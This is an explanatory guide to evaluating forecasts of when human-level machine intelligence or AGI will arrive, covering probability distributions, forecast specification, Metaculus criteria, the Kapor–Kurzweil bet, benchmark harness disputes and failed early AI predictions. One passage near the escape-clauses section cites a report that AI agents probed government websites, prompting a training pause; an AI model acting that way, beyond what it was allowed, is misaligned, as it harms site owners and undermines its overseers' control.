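# How to Judge Forecasts of When Human-Level Machine Intelligence Will Arrive

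## What a timeline forecast claims and why people doubt it

A timeline forecast is a claim about when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. That level is usually human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as human workers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, and forecasters define it differently. Since the 1950s, researchers have predicted the year such machines would arrive, and critics have disputed their predictions.

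One dispute began in August 2010, when the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil spoke at the Singularity Summit about reverse-engineering the human brain, which means working out how it functions well enough to build a machine or program that does the same. Ganapati wrote in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, a press report of the talk, that the feat "may be only a decade away". The biologist PZ Myers accused Kurzweil of "making up nonsense" in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*.

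### One year, many probabilities

A forecaster who names a year nearly always has other years in mind too. Behind the single number lies a probability distribution, which is just a list that gives each possible year a chance. Take an invented forecaster who, at the end of 2026, divides 100 percentage points among the years in which HLMI might arrive:

| Period | Chance that HLMI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of it |
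|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 7% | 11% |
| 2029 | 10% | 21% |
| 2030 | 9% | 30% |
| 2031 | 7% | 37% |
| 2032 | 5% | 42% |
| 2033 | 4% | 46% |
| 2034 | 4% | 50% |
| 2035–2044 | 20% | 70% |
| 2045–2064 | 12% | 82% |
| 2065–2100 | 8% | 90% |
| After 2100, or never | 10% | |

The modal year, the single most likely one, is 2029. The forecaster gives HLMI only a 10% chance of arriving that year, and puts the odds at nearly four to one that it will not have arrived by the end of 2029. The median year, by which the forecaster gives HLMI a 50% chance of having arrived, is 2034. The median is later than the mode because HLMI cannot arrive earlier than now but can arrive any number of years later, so the probabilities are concentrated in the earlier years, with a long tail over the later ones.

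The average is a third date a forecaster could give. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out that many listeners will assume the speaker means the average, which is undefined if the forecaster puts any probability on AGI never coming. The forecaster can still average over the cases in which it does come. For the table, that average is about 2040, counting only arrivals by 2100 and spreading each row's chance evenly over its years. A forecaster with this one set of beliefs could therefore honestly answer 2029, 2034 or 2040.

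With AGI in place of HLMI, the statement "There is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030" agrees with the table, but "AGI by 2030" does not. If 2030 ends without AGI, whoever said "AGI by 2030" was wrong, while the 30% forecaster had given that outcome a 70% chance. AGI in 2030 wouldn't refute the 30% forecast either, which is why one outcome reveals so little about a probability. In conversation, people tend to drop the percentage. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) observes that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

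Several newspapers reported the year in the title of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, as a confident prediction. The bare year in the title made this mistake easy to make. Eli Lifland, one of the team, explained on the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that basically all of them saw 2027 as close to the modal year, while Kokotajlo's median had already moved later. The group's own account, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), gives the medians at publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. When the group later released a new model, some of the newspapers compared the old modal year with the new model's output at median settings, which is a different kind of number. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

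Kokotajlo's actual distribution has the same lopsided shape as the invented one. It covers the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As Ord reported it in early 2026, the distribution peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and its middle 80% ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

### Four kinds of doubt

People who doubt a timeline forecast may mean that the date is wrong, that the method cannot yield a date, that the forecaster is unreliable or has an interest in the answer, or that nobody can know. Each objection needs a different kind of proof. For example, when Myers attacked Kurzweil's method, Kurzweil first answered that he had said two decades, not one. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, replied that he didn't care, since he had never made an issue of the timescale.

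To show that a date is wrong, a critic has to offer a different probability distribution and evidence for it, which is about as much work as making the forecast. The AI company Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", roughly AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research restated the prediction in testable terms, asked what progress it would require before 2027, and argued that it was unlikely to come true. An argument like this moves probability from the early years to later ones, and a critic can make it without believing that the event is impossible. The neurologist Steven Novella, in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), expected brain modelling to succeed eventually but thought the hurdles and breakthroughs on the way were "impossible to predict".

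Myers's own complaint was about Kurzweil's method. Myers asked why the forecast was not five years, or fifty, and pointed out that Kurzweil had given no starting value for his exponential growth and no way to measure how much neuroscientists know, how much they need to know or how fast they are learning it. For this kind of criticism to succeed, the critic has to show that the forecaster's reasoning does not determine the date. The date could still be right even if the argument for it is bad. A reader who accepts the criticism falls back on whatever probability the other evidence supports, which need not be low.

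Some forecasters now estimate when human-level AI will arrive by extending charts of the length of task that AI can complete. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that these charts track performance on benchmarks (standard tests), and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing far shorter tasks in real work. He also claims that this gap is widening, which matters because forecasters could correct for a fixed delay between benchmarks and real work by moving the date later.

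There are two kinds of doubt about forecasters, and one is that they are unreliable. To show this, a critic needs a list of dated predictions that includes both hits and misses, and a rule for grading them that was chosen in advance. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) opens with Kurzweil's 2005 statement that "By 2010 computers will disappear", but one prediction is not enough to show that a forecaster is unreliable.

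It is easy to accuse forecasters of self-interest. The economist Tim Harford wrote in the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that forecasts win attention and build reputations; Roger Babson, one of the first economic forecasters, did well by advertising his more successful forecasts. Company insiders may also have money at stake. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), a column on Anthropic's stock-market debut that November, says insiders' alarming forecasts may be exaggerated "in service of relevance or funding", spectacularly wrong, or right.

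A critic who points out that a forecaster has a motive to exaggerate still has to show that the motive distorted the forecast, and preferably by how much. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, together with the general public. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, but anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Todd is not neutral, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he scored forecasts of near-term progress, not of when HLMI will arrive. Still, his result is evidence against dismissing a forecast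 because of who made it. Sceptics also have reputations to protect, and Myers made his own predictions for 2020 in the same post in which he mocked Kurzweil's.

The remaining claim, that nobody can know, sounds modest but is hard to establish. Taken strictly, it requires that the evidence favour no span of years over any other, and few people who make the claim hold to it that strictly. Harford quotes the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", but Hinton was talking about the probability that AI brings doom, not about dates, and he had just called 10% "not unreasonable". Ord also thinks the evidence is too thin to pin down the date, and concludes that one should spread one's probabilities widely. His own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and his middle 80% runs from three to a hundred years ahead.

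Not knowing when human-level machine intelligence will arrive is no reason to assume that it is far off. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that he could not rule out arrival within nine months, though he thought it less likely. He compares an official who hears "the experts are unsure" and carries on as usual to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't.

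Some researchers go further and deny that there is a single event whose date could be forecast, because a system may write expert code and fail at elementary physics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and human researchers checked, answers that if the definition requires all tasks, AI with uneven abilities has not met it yet. Uneven abilities do make progress hard to judge. A system that beats people in 80% of fields may be very close to the goal or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contain.

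### Calibration and reference classes

Calibration is the match between the probabilities someone states and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. If those events happen 60% of the time, 30% was far too low. A single forecast shows almost nothing about calibration, so judging it takes many. Someone who gives every day of the year the same average chance of rain will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Graders therefore also use measures such as the Brier score, on which forecasters do better if they can tell the wet days from the dry ones.

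A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate a starting probability for a new one. If two of twenty similar promises came true on time, 10% is a reasonable starting estimate for the twenty-first, before looking at its details. The difficulty is deciding which cases are similar enough to include. Sarma and colleagues describe a dispute over this in forecasts of how fast capable AI would spread through the economy. Those who expect a slow spread compare AI with electricity, which produced no measurable productivity gains for decades. Those who expect a fast spread point to the record speed at which people adopted AI chatbots, and add that sufficiently capable systems could help install themselves, which electrical equipment could not do. Both comparisons rest on real history, but the choice between them determines much of the forecast before anyone has looked closely at AI, so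 a forecaster ought to name the reference class and try at least one alternative.

### Why the judging is hard

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that expert forecasters were often too vague to be held to account. His remedy, as Harford describes it, was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. That works for a currency crisis, but HLMI will arrive at most once, so forecasters can't be graded on earlier arrivals, and the wait may outlast their careers. Graders can use shorter-term questions instead, as Todd did. But Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster who is well calibrated on next year's test scores may be poorly calibrated on the arrival of general intelligence. They also see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of the subject relative to superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

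Because these forecasts take so long to test, it is hard to tell whether a forecaster who changes a date is learning from new evidence or retreating from a failing prediction. According to the AI Futures Project's record of its members' views, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2027 by the end of 2022, and December 2030 in January 2026. Each change may have been a fair response to the evidence, and outsiders can at least examine them because the old figures are public. Myers, by contrast, suspected Kurzweil of choosing a date so far ahead that nobody who remembered the prediction would be around to confront him when it failed.

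Many forecasters are also building the technology they forecast. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as saying in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Builders see unreleased results, but they also raise money based on what they expect, so their forecasts may be both better informed and more biased than an outsider's.

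Forecasts can alter the outcome they predict. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The chip industry turned it into a shared schedule, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An early date for AGI might likewise come true partly because people believed it and put money and talent into the field. Forecasters also share friends and incentives with people at the laboratories, so they may all err in the same direction. If so, agreement among ten forecasters is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent ones.

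Given these difficulties, it helps to take the questions in a fixed order. The first step is to state which ability is forecast, by what year and with what probability, because the same table can give 2029 or 2034 depending on how the claim is stated. The second is to get a starting probability from the track records of earlier AI predictions and of the person making this one. The third is to test the argument for the date, since a good argument is a reason to move away from that starting probability. Surveys and forecasting panels come next, because the same argument may already have persuaded their members and should not be counted twice. New evidence, such as a benchmark result or a missed deadline, comes last, when there are definite probabilities to update. The same steps apply to a sceptic who says "not before 2060", since that is also a timeline forecast.

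## Stating exactly what is being forecast

Other people can score a forecast only if the forecaster has specified the event, the threshold, the date, the probability, the conditions and the judge. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, told the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that he expected AGI within two to three years. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) puts that at 2028 or 2029. His statement gives an event and a rough date, but anyone scoring it would have to look elsewhere for the threshold, probability, conditions and judge.

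### The six parts and their usual faults

Forecasters often use one label for several events. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that an "AI timeline" can mean, among other things, the time until a system has particular abilities, until AI changes something in the physical world, until humans have no real part in AI research, or until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. These events could be years apart. Even the date of the first AGI is ambiguous, since a company might run one for months before outsiders hear of it. The forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem in its AGI questions by using the date when the system is first described publicly.

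The threshold is how good the system has to be, and at what. Forecasters often make the mistake of giving an impressive example instead of a limit. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have, and illustrates it with an "Einstein test". In Free Press Journal's account, the tester trains a system on knowledge from before 1911 and sees whether it derives general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), an account of the same interview, gives the cut-off as 1901 and the target as Einstein's work of 1905. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) quotes Hassabis at Davos in January also requiring physical skill of the kind athletes have. Slow progress on robots' physical skills would therefore delay AGI under the January definition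 but not under the October one.

Relative forecasts are hard to track unless someone records when they were made, because "within two to three years" means a later date each time it is repeated. Hassabis said five to ten years in December 2025 and "around 2030" by May 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Marcus converted Hassabis's January forecast, also five to ten years, to 2031–2036. In calendar years, the forecast moved from 2031–2036 to 2028–2029 in nine months, so most of the shortening came from a change of mind rather than the passage of time.

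Many forecasters give a phrase instead of a probability. In April 2026 Hassabis saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, as reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. In 2025 he had been more exact, putting the chance at perhaps 50% within five to ten years, according to Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*. "Very good chance" could mean 60% or 90%, and if the date passes without AGI, that should count much more against a forecast of 90% than one of 60%.

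A forecast's conditions are the circumstances in which it applies. Forecasters tend to leave them unstated or word them so loosely that they can decide afterwards whether the conditions held.

People most often forget to specify who will judge the forecast, which Tetlock's objective measure and deadline leave open. Forecasters who judge their own predictions can be generous, a risk when the roboticist Rodney Brooks rereads his. An outside judge can disappear. *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (Metaculus, 2021) asked about a chatbot contest based on the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. The organisers last held the contest in 2019, and Metaculus closed the question as "Ambiguous" in March 2025.

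### What the current dates refer to

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast in November 2026 after new evidence about the pace of research at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. The SAR milestone is reached roughly when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI.

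Metaculus has two AGI questions, one about a "weakly general" system and a harder one about the "first general" system. Their dates in the table come from the site's list of AGI questions in July 2026. The date for the harder question had hardly changed since March, when a copy on Longterm Wiki showed September 2032.

The last two rows come from groups of experts. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and Grace and colleagues published the results in January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published its panel's dates in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

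| Forecast | Date | What the date refers to | Probability and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | A system with all human cognitive abilities | Neither stated |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 2027 | SAR | "Likely", assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI, July 2026 | August 2028 | One system that passes a Turing test, a language test, a school mathematics exam and a video-game test | 50% |
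| Metaculus, "first general" AI, July 2026 | October 2032 | One system that passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car, and passes knowledge and programming tests | 50% |
| AI Impacts, published January 2024 | 2047 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50%, assuming no major disruption to science |
| FRI's expert panel, April–May 2026 | 2050 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 50%, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

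The dates run from 2027 to 2050. Comparing forecasts from similar groups under different definitions helps show how much of that range comes from the definitions. Metaculus's two questions, which drew about 1,800 and 1,900 people, have dates four years apart. The gap was much larger in the AI Impacts survey, where researchers gave a date almost seventy years later when the wording was about automating every occupation instead of every task.

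Forecasts can differ widely even when the definition is roughly the same. The AI Futures Project also forecasts "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. That is, if anything, a higher bar than FRI's 90th-percentile professional. Yet Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the median FRI expert says 2050. Definitions can't explain that gap. The two groups disagree about how fast AI is improving, and the AI Futures Project had about six more months of evidence.

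FRI's median forecast of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Anyone who held both views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%), so their median year without that condition would be later.

### Metaculus's "weakly general" question

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true. An earlier wording of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* required "a single unified software system" to pass four tests, all easy for a typical college-educated person. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four as reportedly met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

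**The Turing test.** The system must reliably pass a test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". Mollick credited GPT-4.5, a 2025 OpenAI model, with meeting this requirement. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen found that judges took it for the human 73% of the time in five-minute chats. One could dispute whether that result would have won the silver prize, and this can't be tested because the contest no longer exists.

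The language test requires a score of at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns that readers resolve using common sense. Mollick credited GPT-3 with passing, but this is doubtful because its developers reported a score of about 78% in 2020 on Winogrande, the version that Metaculus gives as an example. If GPT-3 did not pass, a later model would have to.

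The system must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college-admission test, working from images of the pages. Mollick credited GPT-4 with passing. The difficulty is that the criteria also require the training data to include fewer than ten SAT exams, which outsiders can't check because AI companies seldom publish what they train on.

The video game test requires the system to learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. Mollick listed it as the only test not yet passed. Laboratories have little commercial reason to attempt it, so it may delay the date for reasons unrelated to ability.

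Mollick's three passes also came from three different models, but the question requires a "unified" system, meaning that one system has to pass everything and be able to explain its answers and report on its own play. The question can still resolve without anyone running the tests, because Metaculus accepts a "confident credible statement" from the developers. If people contest the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

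The harder question leaves the same room for developers' statements. Its full criteria appear in a copy on Manifold, another forecasting site, titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The Turing test lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and uses judges who are told to try to identify the machine. The system must also be able to direct a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari. This requirement may account for much of the four-year gap between the two dates, since a software company could meet all the others without using a robot.

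### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), the stakes are $20,000, which will go to the winner's chosen charity. Kurzweil set out the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), and they are much stricter than those of ordinary chatbot contests.

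A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. Each judge then spends two hours in text chat with each of the four candidates, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. The machine has to succeed in two ways:

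- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three foils.

AI systems of 2026 clearly meet the bet's easier conditions, since they can chat by text and the rules allow every candidate to invent a life story. Whether they can pass for human over two hours is disputed, and a 73% success rate in five-minute chats is weak evidence about that. Kurzweil, who bet that a machine would pass, rejected the claim in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had done so, and predicted a long run of dubious claims. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 85% chance that a machine would win him the bet, in answer to the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020).

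Some of the rules are vague enough that the result could depend on how they are interpreted. A test session must contain at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the machine has to pass. Suppose a machine were so convincing that the judges could only rank the candidates at random. Counting the possible rankings gives it a 9 in 16 chance of passing the ranking test in each trial. Over three independent trials, its chance of success is 92% if it needs one pass, 59% if it needs two, and 18% if it needs all three. The committee has to decide how many passes are required, and if Kurzweil's and Kapor's representatives disagree, the third member could in effect decide the bet.

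The definition of a human is also outdated. The judges, the foils and the committee must all be people who have not enhanced their intelligence with machines, "whether used externally" or implanted. Taken literally, that could exclude anyone who works with an AI assistant. The two men can amend rules that prove unfair or unworkable, and they'll probably have to amend this one.

### Whether anyone could see AGI arrive

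The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that better drafting can't solve the problem. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they compare AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the first bomb had worked, and it had immediate consequences. They expect AGI's arrival to be neither obvious nor immediately consequential, because they think no level of ability marks a sudden change in AI's effect on the world.

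Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each. Some definitions concern impact, such as OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But impact depends on laws, institutions and years of adoption as well as on the system, so nobody can test for it in a laboratory on the day of release. Other definitions concern what happens inside the system, such as whether it understands cause and effect. Researchers can't observe that directly, and systems keep passing the behavioural tests meant to stand in for it. The most common definitions rest on test scores, which developers can raise without making a system more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will be able to identify AGI only in retrospect.

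Events in September 2026 gave some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Brockman was predicting a judgement made in hindsight, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

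OpenAI's headline evidence was a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions and that people can solve completely. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, reported 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with this second harness even at the lowest reasoning setting.

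On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 62.7% for Astra. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which did not come from the standard harness. OpenAI had already raised Sol's score to 38.3% by retaining its reasoning and condensing its context, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings as fair if they were open to all customers and not designed for the test. On that view, 99.9% can be a legitimate score, but it should not be compared with results from the standard harness.

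Neither score shows that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and said it was not claiming that Astra has this ability. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), it reported no score for Astra on GDPval, a test of workplace tasks. Live Science reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, using another version of that test, ranked Astra lower than it had ranked Sol.

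The natural reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is to forecast narrower milestones. If the forecaster names the harness, readers can check whether, and on what day, a forecast such as "A model will score above 95% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026" came true. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, likewise proposed trying Astra on ten specific tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on. Zvi accepts that AI will not begin to improve itself at one exact moment, but thinks it useful to speak of a point by which the process has clearly begun.

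The reply works for milestones that the public can verify. SAR is narrower than AGI, but whether it has been reached depends on which team a company would rather have, and no company has to reveal that preference. Forecasts of narrow milestones are also less useful for judging when AI will be able to do people's jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to forecasts that give a date for "AGI" without further specification. They don't object to watching for particular developments, and they want early warning of AI that rapidly improves itself.

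### Escape clauses

A conditional forecast applies only if some other event happens or fails to happen. The AI Futures Project's date for SAR assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so if such a slowdown occurs, the forecast is neither right nor wrong.

A forecast that assumes no slowdown can make SAR sound more likely than the forecaster thinks it is. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown. The overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%, so SAR is likely in 2027 if there is no slowdown, but slightly unlikely overall. A reader who plans around the date needs the overall probability, and can't work it out unless the forecaster also gives the chance of a slowdown.

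Such a slowdown could realistically happen. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In September it paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). It also dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Lifland and colleagues published after these events and still expected SAR in 2027, so they presumably did not think the pauses were enough to cancel the forecast. A three-month pause at one company, or a two-week pause at all of them, would be harder to classify. Unless the forecaster has specified in advance what counts as a "substantial" slowdown, a missed date will lead to an argument about whether one occurred.

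Cancelled forecasts also distort a track record. Laboratories are most likely to pause when their systems improve alarmingly fast, which is also when an early date looks most likely to be right. The years without a pause will therefore tend to be years of slower progress. Scoring only those years shows how often SAR arrives when nobody chooses to pause, which may differ from how often it would arrive if nobody could. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this gap between conditional and causal questions as a known flaw of conditional forecasting.

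A forecaster can reduce this problem by defining the slowdown numerically, for example as six months in which at least two of the three leading laboratories train no model larger than their current best. If the forecaster also publishes an unconditional probability, that forecast can be scored whether or not the slowdown occurs.

### A version of Hassabis's forecast that a stranger could score

Here is one way to fill in the parts that Hassabis left out:

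> There is a 60% chance that, by 31 October 2029, a single AI system will have passed two tests. (1) It matches a competent professional on each of twenty intellectual tasks, drawn at random from a list of two hundred that a panel publishes by the end of 2026. Critics of current AI nominate half the list. (2) Without a person supplying the central idea, it has produced a new scientific or mathematical theory that at least four of the five panel members rank with the best human work of the previous twenty years. The panel consists of five named scientists with no financial stake in AI, and it rules by 31 January 2030. If nobody submits a system, the answer is no. A pause in AI development does not cancel the forecast.

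The deadline is three years after the interview, the far end of Hassabis's range. The 60% is a guess at what he meant. Someone who expects AGI within three years must think it more likely than not by then, but he could supply a better figure. The forecast has no escape clause because press accounts of the interview mention none. It also doesn't require physical skill, which makes it easier to fulfil than a forecast based on his January definition.

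The twenty tasks are a lenient stand-in for "all" cognitive abilities, since a system that could do only 190 of the 200 would still pass about one time in three. The second test replaces the Einstein test, which would require someone to train a capable model on only old texts and prove that the training data contained no later physics. The second test's weakness is its deadline for the verdict, since scientists may need years to recognise an important theory. General relativity, for example, dates from 1915, but the eclipse observations that made it famous came in 1919.

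Marcus shares Hassabis's January definition but expects no AGI this decade, so both could assign a probability to this statement. The Brier score squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If Marcus gave the statement 5%, their scores would differ clearly. Hassabis would score 0.16 and Marcus about 0.90 if it proved true, and Hassabis would score 0.36 and Marcus 0.0025 if it proved false.

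## Comparing the forecast with earlier predictions about AI

People have been predicting human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) since the 1950s, and Hassabis joined them when he predicted AGI within two to three years. HLMI has not arrived, so every forecast whose date has passed was wrong. Critics of new forecasts usually cite a few of these failures, often second-hand, and some of the quotations mean less than they seem to.

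### The best-known failures

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made four ten-year predictions in a talk that Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. They published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon's prediction that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. He also predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem, that a computer would write music that critics valued, and that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. He gave no date for HLMI, and said only that machines would match the range of human problem-solving "in a visible future".

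Simon wrote that machines "will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man ...". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that lists failed forecasts, dates this sentence to 1965, and its page *Herbert A. Simon* gives the source as his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI predictions to their original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which would make the deadline 1980 instead of 1985.

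Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But Simon's reason was comparative advantage, the economic principle that people and machines will each do the work in which their relative advantage is greatest, so there would be jobs for people even if machines were better at everything. Simon was therefore claiming that machines would be able to do all human work, though not necessarily as cheaply as people, and this was false in both 1980 and 1985.

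Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, grew more confident in his predictions during the 1960s. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his generation's lifetime; he died in 2016. By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation means thirty years, the 1967 prediction had failed by 1997.

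The most extreme quotation may not be genuine. Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quotes Minsky as predicting that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Muehlhauser found that Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who helped build the robot and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also misspelled the robot's name, which was Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

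Minsky recalled thinking at the time that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that range before 1981, so Minsky may have remembered his earlier view as more cautious than it was. Still, nobody should use the 1970 quotation as evidence without mentioning the denial, as The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions does.

The mathematician I. J. Good is quoted less often, but he stated his forecasts more precisely. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, within a factor of 1.5, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year by which machines would be designing better machines and causing an explosion in science. In 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he gave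 in 1962.

### Chess, thirty years late

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, forty years after Simon and Newell had predicted that a computer would be champion within ten. The following year, in an email exchange with a computer scientist (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998), Simon called their four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again, for the same reasons.

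Simon deserves some credit, because he was less wrong than anyone who said in 1957 that no machine would ever beat the world chess champion. But he predicted it would happen within ten years, and a forecaster who gets full credit whenever the event happens is never penalized for missing a deadline. If he had given his prediction a 90% chance, his Brier score would have been 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1. If he had spread his probabilities over many years, he would have earned some credit for whatever he put on the 1990s.

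Mastery of chess also turned out to be a weaker sign of general intelligence than early researchers had expected. According to a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intelligence, but Deep Blue could only play chess. A forecaster can thus correctly predict a milestone and still be wrong about what it will show. The same could happen to someone who now treats a particular benchmark score as a sign that AGI is near.

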